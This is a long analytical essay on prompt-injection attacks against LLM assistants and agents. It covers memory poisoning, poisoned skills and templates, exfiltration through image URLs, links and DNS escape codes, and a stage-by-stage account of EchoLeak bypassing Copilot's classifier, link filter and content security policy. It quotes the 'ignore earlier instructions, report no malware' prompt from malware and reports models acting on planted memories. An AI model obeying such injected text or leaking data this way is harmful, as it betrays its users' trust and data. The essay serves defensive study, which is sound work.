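The authority of a memory is even harder to determine. A preference that the employee typed into a settings page has medium authority, and one that software extracted from a conversation has none. A note that the employee wants amounts in euros could be either. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) points out that applications often insert memories into the system prompt, which models learn to trust. When an instruction from an email is saved this way, the training that was supposed to protect the model from it makes the model more likely to follow it.

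### Channels that a system treats as its own

An application reads some text as part of its own setup, although outsiders may have influenced or written it.

| Channel | Who writes it | When the application reads it | Why the application trusts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | The model or a separate memory program, from earlier conversations | At the start of a task, or when it resembles the request | It appears to record what the user wants |
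| Configuration and prompt templates | The user, or anyone who can change the project | When the user opens the project or starts a task | It is where developers put their own instructions |
| Installed skills | The skill's author and anyone who edits the file later | When a task calls for the skill | The user chose to install it |
| MCP tool descriptions | Whoever runs the server | On connection, before the model picks a tool | They come with tools that the user connected |
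| Messages from other agents | Another model, often after reading outside content | During a shared task | They come from inside the same system |

Memories can form in two ways. In ChatGPT, the model saves a memory with a tool call. With a program such as Mem0, separate software reads the conversation and extracts facts from it, so the model talking to the user doesn't decide what to keep. Either way, a line from a supplier's email can end up stored as if it were a fact about the employee. Microsoft, which calls this memory poisoning, explains that the assistant then treats the injected text as a legitimate preference. A planted memory can also be hard to remove. United Nations University describes CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot that Microsoft patched in August 2026. When a user asked for a summary of a malicious page, Copilot could store the attacker's instructions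 in memory, where they survived password changes and sign-outs. To remove them reliably, the user had to review and reset Copilot's memory settings.

Many coding tools read instructions for the assistant from a file in the project. McHugh's examples are the Cursor editor's rules file and GitHub Copilot's instructions file. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a way to limit what coding agents may do. Its method treats the user's private settings as trusted but not configuration files inside the repository, because any contributor can change those. Private settings and repository files may contain the same sort of instruction in the same format, so a program has to track where each came from.

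A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a procedure. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents such as OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer, against injections in skill files, emails from trusted senders and web pages. Injections in skill files succeeded most often. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested seven models with attacks planted in several kinds of stored state, and reusable skills were again the most vulnerable. The higher success rate doesn't by itself make skills the greater risk, because an attacker has to get a skill file installed or altered, while anyone can send an email.

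Attacks through stored state generally seem to be effective. *Your Agent, Their Asset* ran 12 attack scenarios on a live copy of OpenClaw with four models and sorted the agent's stored state into capability, identity and knowledge. Poisoning any one of these raised the average attack success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%.

An MCP tool description can affect the model's plan even if the model never calls the tool. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) therefore proposes that a separate model that cannot call tools inspect each description when the application registers the tool. This model also inspects suspicious results after a call, because a tool with a harmless description can still return malicious text.

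McHugh describes an attack on agents that pass work to each other. In an authorised test of an account-management system, the attacker disguised a message as an internal task for a second agent, the account manager, and claimed that the session was running an approved diagnostic. The second agent looked up a customer with a search term that contained an SQL injection, and the database's response appeared in the chat. The attacker therefore seems to have been the user, which would make the injection direct, although the second agent received the request from another agent. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, adds that shared content can reach many agents at once, for example on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

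### Three cases

In the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory, the injected instruction was in an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Chang and colleagues describe the sequence:

1. The user asked Copilot to summarise the document.
2. Copilot produced the summary and, on the attacker's instruction, asked whether it had been helpful.
3. The user answered. Either a positive or a negative reply met the attacker's condition, and Copilot saved a malicious instruction to its memory.
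4. In later conversations, the saved instruction affected answers that contained the user's secrets.

The question in step 2 delayed the save until the user had written something. This probably made the save look more like a response to the user than to the document. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the discoverer's write-up, lists delayed tool calls as one of the techniques and describes combining the saved memory with a way to send data out. Microsoft assigned the flaws CVE-2026-24299 and has patched them.

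In the skill case, the attacker took a legitimate skill about security practices from OpenAI's curated collection and added an instruction in Unicode tag characters, which most programs don't display. A person who opened the file would see only the original advice. When a user installed the altered skill and invoked it in Anthropic's Claude, the whole file entered the context, including the hidden instruction to run a command of the attacker's choice.

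Chang and colleagues label the skill a trusted source because the user had accepted it as a resource for the agent. But the user had accepted only the visible text, and could not have detected a later alteration from the original collection's reputation. A review screen that showed the hidden characters would have helped more than a stricter rule about which collections to use.

Eclipse Theia, an open-source platform for building code editors, loaded prompt templates automatically (CVE-2026-46580). A prompt template is text that an application uses to build its instructions to the model. If a repository includes a template, anyone who can change the repository can write some of those instructions, and a programmer may load them just by opening the project.

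Damianakis and Psounis's formal definition doesn't cover malicious templates that put the attacker's text in the system prompt s. It places that text only in the user's message u or the outside data d. Classified by the attacker's identity, the injection is still indirect because the attacker is an outsider, but a model that gives s the highest priority will give the attacker's text the developer's authority. Under the rule in *Authority Is Not a String*, a template from a repository should count as untrusted, whatever role the application gives it.

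### Whether persistence is a delivery channel

Suppose Monday's invoice from a printing firm contains a line telling the assistant to save a rule to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address, and the assistant saves it. On Thursday, an employee asks for a summary of a legitimate invoice from another supplier. The application adds the assistant's saved memories to the context as usual, and the assistant sends a copy of the invoice to the attacker.

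McHugh would record one attack, delivered indirectly by email, with a separate field for persistence in memory. "Persistence is not a third delivery value," he writes. His record shows that the attacker needed only an email address, and the count stays at one attack however many invoices leak.

The attacker's email isn't in Thursday's context, so an email filter has nothing malicious to inspect that day. Chang and colleagues stress that the stored rule may be retrieved as trusted guidance even though it came from an untrusted source. A policy that stops outside emails from triggering messages would block an instruction to send Monday's invoice immediately, but it could let Thursday's copy through because the instruction now comes from memory.

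Recording only the delivery from memory would also be misleading, because it would suggest that the attacker had access to the memory store and would make forty leaked invoices look like forty attacks. In the Copilot memory case, Chang and colleagues label the source as untrusted, based on the document, and record the change to agent state separately.

It makes more sense to record two linked entries:

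| | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery channel | Email | Memory |
| Trust label | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Resulting action | Saves a rule | Sends out a copy of the invoice |

Memory is then a delivery channel, and persistence is the link between the entries rather than a channel of its own. The action that results on Monday creates the delivery channel used on Thursday. The link also shows that one outsider caused both entries, so readers don't need to count them as separate attacks.

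The Copilot case fits this pattern, with a document in place of the email. The skill and template cases need only one entry each, because the attacker's text was already there when the user installed the skill or opened the project, and no injected instruction had to write it. An instruction that takes effect later in the same conversation also needs only one entry, because the original text is still in the context and nothing has been stored for another task. Chang and colleagues give the example of an invoice that tells the agent to send it to an attacker only if the user later asks to pay it.

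### Sleeper Memory: saving, retrieving and acting

Two studies from May 2026 measured how often an attack gets from a document or email into memory and then into a later action. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the process as

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M), and later y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

An assistant with persistent memory can save information from a user's request and any attached document. In a later session, it retrieves some of its saved memories and uses them to respond to a new request. A memory attack works only if the assistant saves the attacker's false memory, later retrieves it, and acts on it.

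The researchers paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 attacker goals. Of these, 500 concerned the assistant's conversation, such as a false preference for a brand, and 200 concerned its actions, such as uploading files to a certain address. One language model wrote a reusable attack template, and another criticised failed attempts until the template worked on many documents. For the later stages, the researchers put planted memories among harmless ones and started new sessions without the document. Half of the new requests were related to the planted memory.

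The results for action goals, with related requests in the last two columns, were:

| Model | Saved the memory | Memory retrieved later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

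The models differ most in what they save. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually didn't save the false memory, often refusing explicitly, but it acted on the memory in 60% of cases when the researchers inserted it directly. Its resistance depended on scrutinizing the document, and it applied little of that scrutiny to its own memory.

The 60% to 89% figure in the abstract covers only the last step. From document to action, the success rate was between 3% and 66% for related requests and at most 5% for unrelated ones. For conversational goals with related requests, it was between 41% and 73.9%. These rates are still high for an attacker who wrote one document and was absent from the later session.

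The application around the model also affected the rate. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 91.5% in the table above, where the model saved memories itself, to 46.5% when a separate memory program decided what to keep. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories in a setup like Claude's or Gemini's, which presents documents and memory tools differently.

One tested defense was to mark outside content as untrusted and tell the model not to form memories from it. On conversational goals, this cut the saving rate from 99.8% to 4.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 95.0% to 4.8% for Kimi-K2.6. The rate was still 69.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a correct trust label helps only to the extent that the model acts on it.

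Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks on the public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. Because they chose attacks that had already worked, these figures confirm that the flaw affects real products but don't estimate how often a new attack would succeed.

### Trojan Hippo: a hundred sessions later

Das and colleagues tested whether a memory planted by one email would survive ordinary use. Their simulated assistant read the attacker's email and then went through 100 harmless sessions. The user then asked about money, health, law, tax or identity documents and included personal details. The attack succeeded if the assistant emailed all of those details to the attacker.

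They used an automated search to write the attack emails. In each round, a model proposed eight variants, and the search kept the better ones for up to 40 rounds. The researchers then tested the best email on new cases, with 60 runs behind each figure. Without defences, success depended heavily on how the application stored memories:

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| History of past sessions, with the oldest text dropped when space runs out | 100% | 60% |
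| Search over pieces of past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| A list that the model updates with a tool | 85% | 15% |
| Facts extracted by Mem0 | 80% | 85% |

The attack did not weaken steadily as more sessions passed, but the figures are noisy. When Das and colleagues shuffled the harmless sessions in 20 trials of the history design, 14 reached 100% success and the rest were much lower. Emails written for GPT-5-mini and reused unchanged on the larger GPT-5 had a 70% success rate with the search design but 0% with Mem0.

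One defence keeps a trust label attached to each memory. Das and colleagues prove that it stops this attack if the application applies four rules:

- A session becomes tainted once the agent reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory.
- A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
- A memory gets the label of the session that saved it.
- The application blocks all outgoing messages from a tainted session.

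The assistant saved the attacker's memory after reading the inbox, so the memory is tainted, and retrieving it taints the later session. The application therefore blocks the message containing the user's details, and the attack fails. This proof assumes that labels follow the text everywhere. Das and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover an agent that copies tainted content into a memory labelled as clean.

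In the invoice example, Monday's session would be tainted, so the rule about copying invoices would be tainted too. Thursday's session would inherit the taint, and the assistant could not send the copy. It also could not send an ordinary reply to a supplier, because it has to read the supplier's email first. The employee would have to send or approve the reply by hand.

Das and colleagues compared this cost with three looser defences. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and the search design, they found:

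| Defence | Attack success | Average success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Cut each memory to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% |
| Save nothing in sessions that read the inbox | 5% | 71% |
| Block sending from tainted sessions | 0% | 71% |

Averaging across seven kinds of task hides complete failures. For example, an assistant that saves only the user's messages loses most of its ability to recall a plan it suggested itself. One that saves nothing after reading the inbox can't remember anything from emails. The best choice depends on whether people use the assistant mainly to remember things or to answer mail.

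### DualView: labels outside the memory store

Agents also store text in ordinary files, which have no memory labels. In *DualView*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) study agents such as OpenClaw that share a computer with their users. Earlier defences replaced untrusted text with a placeholder, so the model that chooses tool calls could move the text but not read it. But these defences tracked untrusted text only within the context. If the agent saved a web page to a file and opened the file later, they treated the attacker's text as trusted data. Kim and colleagues call this stored indirect prompt injection.

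DualView keeps two versions of the content, so that people and ordinary programs get the original text while the agent continues to see the placeholder. Writing only the placeholder to the file would leave the user with a report that has placeholders where the news should be. DualView is an OpenClaw plugin that sends each tool call to the right version and keeps the two synchronized. It covers files, the network, the command line and messages to other agents.

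Kim and colleagues tested the defense on a set of indirect injections and on PinchBench, a collection of tasks for agents. The defense blocked every attack, including the stored ones, and the agent completed nearly as much ordinary work as it did without protection.

*ZoneClaw* (2026) argues against this kind of isolation because an agent that can't take in outside content can't learn much from its surroundings. It instead lets the agent keep outside content in an untrusted zone, where the content has no authority, and promotes a claim to trusted status only under set conditions. A supplier's new address could still be useful to the invoice assistant in the untrusted zone, but the rule to copy every invoice would have no force there.

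## Altered answers and disclosed data

An injected instruction can do harm even if the application calls no tools beyond those the user requested. The assistant may give a false answer, or it may include private data in its answer in a form that makes the user's browser or terminal send the data to the attacker.

### Same steps, different content

Chang and colleagues define content-only manipulation as an injection that changes the content of an agent's actions but not their sequence. The attacker may change the details of a tool call, such as the amount of a payment, or the final answer, which they also count as an action. If the injection adds, removes, replaces or reorders actions, they call it tool-selection manipulation, even if it also changes content.

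When an employee asks the invoice assistant for a summary, the assistant normally makes one email search and writes one answer. If a line in the invoice makes it report $50 instead of $500, the log still shows one search and one answer, so a defence that compares the names and order of tool calls with an approved plan does not detect the change. The same defence can miss a line that changes the account number on a payment the employee requested, because the assistant still calls the right tool. If the line that changes the total also tells the assistant to forward the invoice, the defence may block the forwarding but leave the false total in the answer.

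Current models that resist crude attacks may still be vulnerable to attacks that change only content. Chang and colleagues took 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent work, and paired each with one of the benchmark's attacks. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40. The researchers then had another model rewrite each case so that the attack stayed on the user's topic, changed only content, and took effect only under a stated condition. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. Because the rewriting changed three properties at once, it is unclear how much of the increase came from restricting the attack to content.

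### When a wrong answer is a security matter

Bing Chat's denial that Einstein won a Nobel Prize embarrassed Microsoft but gave nobody access to anything. A wrong answer becomes a security matter when a person or a program acts on it and the attacker benefits. In David C's recruitment example, a changed recommendation gets an unsuitable candidate an interview. Damianakis and Psounis mention a support bot that an attacker forces to recommend a competitor, so the bot's owner loses sales. An altered answer can do more harm when people check less. For example, the false invoice total could get a bill past an employee who approves small amounts without a second signature.

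A dishonest supplier could commit ordinary fraud by printing a false total on an invoice, which the assistant would report accurately. Injection lets the attacker make the assistant's answer differ from the document, so that anyone who opens the invoice sees $500 while the accounts software records $50. It can also change what the assistant reports about someone else's document, for instance if one bidder's offer contains a line that makes the assistant score a rival's offer lower.

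### Forged compliance documents

Watson and colleagues, whose comparison of delivery methods came up earlier, studied a setting in which companies do rely on the answer. Manufacturers receive data sheets, inspection notes and shipping manifests from many sources and can use language models to turn them into standard documents. The study covered six such tasks:

- digital product passports, which the European Union will soon require for nearly all products,
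- hazard summaries for chemicals,
- maintenance work orders,
- compliance records extracted from supplier offers,
- quality-control reports,
- customs classifications.

The researchers wrote synthetic source documents for each task and added one of five kinds of malicious instruction. Across 3,000 trials, 1,953 attacks succeeded, or 65.1%. Success depended more on what the instruction asked for than on the type of document:

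| What the instruction asked for | Lowest rate for any task | Highest rate for any task |
|---|---|---|
| Change a fact | 74% (supplier offers) | 97% (maintenance) |
| Leave out required information | 27% (maintenance) | 78% (quality control) |
| Break the required format | 61% | 71% |
| Reveal information that should stay out | 61% | 71% |
| Drop part of the task and do something else | 36% (customs) | 58% (maintenance) |

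The choice of model mattered even more. Three small open models, from Qwen, Meta and Mistral, followed the malicious instructions in 84% to 90% of trials. GPT-4o did so in 55.8% and Claude Sonnet in 10.7%. (Watson and colleagues list the Claude model as 4.6 Sonnet but call it Sonnet 5 in their results.) The overall rate of 65.1% therefore mostly reflects small or old models and is a poor estimate for leading ones.

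Even Claude changed a fact in 45% of the trials that instructed it to, although it followed each of the other kinds of instruction at most 5% of the time. GPT-4o changed the fact every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction because it only says that a value is wrong and should be different. A clerk might also accept a correction found in a supplier's data sheet. Some of these successes may therefore show that the model treated a false document as accurate, rather than that it followed an outsider's command. Either way, a company could end up publishing the wrong hazard class. Watson and colleagues recommend checking important facts against more than one source.

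A program scored each trial by searching the output for text that would appear if the attack had worked. The researchers didn't test whether an inspector or a customs system would have accepted the forged documents. In one procurement task, Claude noted an embedded instruction to set the price at one cent but used the real total of $11,040. In another, it warned that a confidential reference number seemed out of place in the supplier's document, but disclosed the number by printing it in the warning.

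### A "no malware" verdict

Malware authors have tried to alter the answers of security tools. McHugh describes a sample that the security firm Check Point documented in 2025. Someone uploaded it anonymously in early June to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and text inside the program suggests that its author called the project Skynet. The program also contained a prompt telling any language model that analysed it to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware.

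The instruction failed on the models that Check Point tested, so Skynet is evidence of an attempt at this kind of attack but has no resulting action in the sense used here. A working version could be serious because some systems act on a model's verdict automatically. If a mail scanner delivers every attachment that its model labels clean, one false verdict lets malware in, even though the model does nothing beyond giving that verdict. McHugh suggests that attackers could use the same approach to suppress alerts or rewrite an investigator's findings, though he presents these as possibilities, not observed cases.

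The author of Skynet didn't need to hear back from the model. An attacker who wants data does.

### How data gets back to the attacker

An attacker can obtain data through an application only if the data is in the model's context and some route, called the return channel, carries it out. For example, an outsider who plants text in an invoice normally can't see the assistant's answer, which appears on the employee's screen, and so needs another way to receive it. A description of an attack should list the return channel separately, because a vendor can close one route without changing what the model reads, and an attacker can switch to another route while keeping the rest of the attack.

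| Return channel | What the model writes | What delivers the data | What the victim has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reply | The data itself | The application's normal answer | Nothing, if the attacker is the user |
| Image | An image whose address contains the data | The browser, as it displays the answer | Nothing beyond ordinary use |
| Link | A link whose address contains the data | The browser, after a click | Click the link |
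| DNS lookup | Control characters and a domain name that contains the data | The terminal, as it prints the answer | Nothing beyond ordinary use |

In direct injection, the attacker can read the disclosed data in the chatbot's reply. A customer who gets a shop's chatbot to print its system prompt, for example, sees it immediately. An outsider who can't see the reply gets the data this way only if someone shares the answer. The confidential number in Claude's warning would reach anyone to whom the company sent the finished document.

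Images can disclose data because many chat applications display model output written in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. To include a picture, the model writes a web address with a few punctuation marks around it. The chat page turns this into an image element, and the browser requests the picture from the server named in the address. The request includes the rest of the address, which the server needs to find the file. If the model has put private data there, the attacker can read it in the server's log, as in SearchLeak, even if no picture exists. The browser makes the request as it would for any picture on a web page, and the model never connects to the network.

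A link can carry the same address, but the victim has to click it and so has a chance to notice something odd. McHugh cites an attack on Slack's AI assistant that used such a link. Some programs also ask for confirmation before opening a link. *Terminal DiLLMa*, Embrace The Red's account of attacks through command-line tools, reports that the code editor VS Code did this when a terminal inside it displayed a link with stolen data in the address.

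DNS lookups are a less obvious way to disclose data. Before connecting to a named site, a computer uses DNS to look up the site's numerical address. The lookup contains the full name, including anything in front of the main domain, and ends up at a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data that the victim's computer has placed at the start of a name, even if the computer never connects to the site. McHugh notes that DNS lookups get through many network controls that block web requests.

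A developer can limit images and links to a list of approved sites, but the list is safe only if attackers can't exploit anything those sites do. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison warns about entries that cover all of a cloud provider's subdomains, because an attacker may be able to rent one and log the requests it receives. EchoLeak exploited a different weakness in such a list.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

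Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses it as a case study. Only employees could use Copilot, but an outside attacker needed only an employee's email address.

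Microsoft ran a classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming content. The attackers got past it by addressing the instructions in their email to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Such wording is hard to tell from normal office mail, as the LLMail-Inject contest also showed.

**Retrieval.** The email had no effect until Copilot retrieved it in response to an employee's question. Ravia assumes that Copilot uses a common search method that turns each passage into a point in a mathematical space and picks the points nearest to the question. With this method, a short email occupies one point and matches few questions. An attacker can cover more of the space by sending many emails, or one long email that the software splits into many passages.

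Aim Labs also tried swapping characters at random, for example writing 5 for s. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered version fell as low as 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Two phrases on unrelated subjects, greeting cards and the philosophy of science, scored higher. A language model should still be able to read the altered text, so swapping characters would be an efficient way to spread copies of the instructions across the embedding space. But the researchers didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they settled for repeating the instructions under topic headings.

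Once the email was in the context, its instructions told Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information there. Copilot could leak the chat history, any files or messages it had fetched to answer the question, and details the application loads in advance, such as the user's and organisation's names. An employee who asked about holiday rules would have exposed less than one who asked about a planned merger. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning text from an untrusted outsider made the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

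The instructions told Copilot to put the secret in a web address. Copilot deleted outside links from its answers, but only if they used the usual Markdown notation. Its filter missed reference-style links, which have a label in the text and the address on a separate line. A link in this form leaked the data if the employee clicked it. The attackers then used the same notation for an image, which removed the need for a click.

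The browser still blocked the image because Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may fetch images. The list included many Microsoft sites but not the attacker's server, so Aim Labs looked for a listed site that would forward a request. The researchers first found an address in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found a preview service in Microsoft Teams that would fetch any address without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams requested the attacker's address with the secret in it.

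The email also told its recipient never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot therefore left the email out of its list of sources. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft was working on a fix for EchoLeak by April 2025 and applied it to its servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, the same day as Microsoft's advisory, and Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips images and links written in the overlooked notation from outside content. They also mention reports of new options that keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. These measures restrict what enters and leaves Copilot, but they don't stop the model from following a politely worded request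 in an email that gets through. A year later, SearchLeak used Bing to pass on an image request, much as EchoLeak had used Teams.

EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration with no known victims, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from a production AI system. Willison (2025) also described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious source or could extract only very limited data, and that EchoLeak had neither constraint.

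### Printed characters that caused a DNS lookup

A terminal is a window in which people type commands and read the results as text. Terminals also process invisible control characters, called ANSI escape codes, that change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen. Security researchers have long known that a malicious text file can misuse these codes. In 2023, David Leadbeater showed that one of them made Apple's macOS Terminal perform a DNS lookup.

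Language models can write these codes too. Embrace The Red built a small command-line tool that sent a file to GPT-4o and printed the summary. Instructions hidden in a file or web page made the model produce codes that beeped, flashed, cleared the screen or copied text to the clipboard. The model could also read control characters, so an attacker could put the codes in the file and have the model repeat them. Combined with Leadbeater's discovery, this let an attacker send out anything in the model's context.

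Chang and colleagues describe a version that uses a spreadsheet. The attacker writes an instruction in one cell, and it takes effect when the user asks a command-line assistant about a customer called Johann. The model collects information from other rows and writes it into an escape code in its answer. Terminal executes the code as it prints the answer and looks up a domain name that contains the customers' data.

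The model called no tool, so Chang and colleagues label the attack content-only manipulation. They give the same label to a false invoice total, although this attack leaked data. The label describes what the injection changes in the agent's behaviour, so it isn't enough by itself to judge how serious an attack is. A flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, led to a similar leak in a different way. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* reports that an injected instruction made the agent run a command that performed the DNS lookup, so a log of the agent's commands would have contained the evidence.

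An ordinary text file could trigger the same behaviour in Terminal, but a fixed code in a file can only send text that the attacker already wrote there. The model read the private rows and inserted them into the code. A command-line tool can prevent this by converting control characters into visible symbols before it prints an answer, which Embrace The Red recommends as the default. This works however the attacker words the instruction. Apple has also changed Terminal to stop performing these lookups, according to Security Arsenal's *macOS Terminal ANSI Escape Code DNS Exfiltration* (2026), and published no CVE number with the fix.

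### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced cases of this kind to a simple rule. An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content,
- the ability to communicate externally.

Willison wrote mainly for people who combine tools from different suppliers, since no single vendor can stop data from leaking out of the combined system. He also distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. He concludes that users can stay safe only by avoiding systems that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

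According to the rule, the three conditions together make theft possible, and removing any one of them prevents it. EchoLeak fits the first claim, since Copilot met all three conditions for every customer, but the attackers still had to defeat a classifier, a link filter and a content security policy. Willison's statement that an attacker can "easily" trick such an agent is too sweeping for a well-defended product, because the defences determine how much work the theft takes. Damianakis and Psounis report that practitioners work from a more cautious assumption, that nothing about the model's own behaviour can make an agent safe once all three conditions are present.

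The claim that each condition is necessary holds only if the conditions are read broadly.

Private data can include system prompts, chat histories and information a user gives during the conversation, as well as files and mailboxes. For example, Greshake and colleagues had Bing Chat coax a user into giving his name, which the application held no private record of beforehand.

Untrusted content has to mean any text an attacker controls, which is roughly Willison's definition. If it meant only text that the system's policy labels untrusted, the altered skill from the previous section would be a counterexample, because the user had accepted it as a trusted resource. The attacker's text and the private data can also arrive at different times. In the Trojan Hippo tests, the assistant read the attacker's email a hundred sessions before the user mentioned any personal details, so a developer who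 checked each session separately could miss the combination.

External communication is the easiest condition to overlook. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, and the spreadsheet assistant needed no network tool. A developer who found no tool that sends anything could wrongly conclude that the condition wasn't met. The browser and the terminal also count as external communication, and in direct injection so does the reply, because the attacker reads it.

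With these readings, all three conditions are present in each case of disclosure below. The other harms need only one of them:

| Case | Private data | Attacker's text | Route out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Files and messages in the context | Email | Image request through Teams |
| Terminal spreadsheet | Other customers' rows | Spreadsheet cell | DNS lookup |
| Customer extracts a shop's system prompt | The system prompt | Typed message | The reply |
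| False invoice total | Not needed | Invoice | Not needed |
| Forged hazard summary | Not needed | Supplier's data sheet | Not needed |
| "No malware" verdict | Not needed | The malware itself | Not needed |

Willison offered the trifecta as a rule about stolen data. These last three cases are consistent with that rule, but they limit what a developer can infer from passing the test. If the company cut off the invoice assistant's outside communication by blocking images, links and outgoing messages, a malicious invoice could no longer leak the contract, but it could still make the assistant report a bill of $50. The employee would have to open the invoice to catch that, or the software would have to compare the total with a separate record, such as the purchase order.

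## Tool use, code execution and lasting changes

Tool-selection manipulation, the counterpart of content-only manipulation, changes which actions an agent takes or the order in which it takes them. The accounts assistant might pay a bill that the employee asked it only to summarise. If the employee asked it to check the price against the contract and then pay, it might pay before checking. Chang and colleagues' definition also covers changes to the conditions under which one action follows another.

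### A requested payment to the wrong account

If the employee does request a payment and the injected instruction changes only the account number, Chang and colleagues would label it content-only manipulation, because the number is an argument of the tool call. The company still loses its money. An injection that adds one pointless file search, by contrast, is tool-selection manipulation but may harm nobody.

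The label depends on how the developer divided up the tools. If an assistant has a single payment tool, diverting the money changes an argument. If it has one tool for approved suppliers and another for new accounts, the same diversion changes which tool is called. A coding agent may have a single tool that runs any command, so deleting a folder instead of listing its contents is only a change of argument. Chang and colleagues marked the label as unknown for two benchmarks of agents that operate a screen, because those agents click and type, and a click has no fixed meaning such as "pay" or "send".

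### What the application must already permit

It makes more sense to sort resulting actions by their effects and the permissions they need. For example, an injected instruction can't make an assistant spend money if the assistant has no way to pay.

| Resulting action | What the application must permit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading other data | Access beyond the material in the task | Opening private repositories during work on a public one |
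| Publishing or sending | Posts, messages or uploads | Posting the contents of a private email as a public comment |
| Spending | Payments or trades | Releasing funds from a cryptocurrency wallet |
| Changing settings | Writing to a configuration file | Switching on commands that the user had not enabled |
| Running code | A terminal or a code interpreter | Downloading malware and starting it |
| Writing to agent state | Memories, settings or skills that last between tasks | Saving a rule to copy every invoice |
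| Spreading | A channel that other people's agents read | Copying the injected instruction into outgoing emails |
| Exhausting resources | Long or repeated processing | Making a model reason at great length |

The rows overlap. An agent's settings are part of its agent state, for instance, and an agent that can run code can often do most of what the other rows describe, because a program can read files, send them and change settings. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes how text on a website or in a GitHub issue made the coding agent Devin download and launch malware. The malware gave the attacker remote control of Devin's machine, so the attacker no longer needed the model.

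*The Promptware Kill Chain* records that in November 2024 someone posing as an administrator persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to release $47,000. The attack was a direct injection, made in a public challenge that invited such attempts.

A single planted text can harm many people if the attack spreads. Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, made email assistants copy the injected instruction into the messages they sent, where other people's assistants would read it. Attacks can also spread through software releases. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) relays Adnan Khan's account of an attack on the coding tool Cline. The attack began with the title of a GitHub issue, which an AI system read while sorting incoming issues, and ended with compromised production releases.

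Researchers have paid little attention to attacks that exhaust resources. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 attack papers. Thirty covered attacks on integrity, mostly by hijacking an agent's goal or actions, four covered data theft, and two covered attacks on availability. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, which covers incidents as well as studies, found that data theft was the most common outcome. Part of the difference may come from labelling, since an attacker who makes an agent email out a file has both hijacked an action and stolen data.

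### Overcoming a refusal or misusing a permission

An injected instruction may call for something the model would refuse, or for something the agent routinely does with the permissions it has. McHugh calls overcoming the refusal "alignment bypass" and misusing the permissions "capability abuse". He distinguishes them because the literature uses "privilege escalation" for both. An attack can involve either, both or neither.

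Claude rejected the PDF's destructive command in plain form and ran it only when it was encoded, so the attack required an alignment bypass. An injected instruction can trigger an unrequested payment to a supplier without such a bypass, because the assistant already pays suppliers as part of its job and only the timing is wrong.

Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that has been induced to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. The assistant, not the attacker, logs in to the bank with valid credentials, so the bank has no reason to reject the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains to companies that deploy agents that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised.

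McHugh includes cases in which an agent's permissions extend well beyond the application where the attack starts. In one, a calendar invitation made Google's assistant operate smart-home devices and start video surveillance through Zoom. The attacker only needed to send an invitation, because the assistant already had permission to control the other applications.
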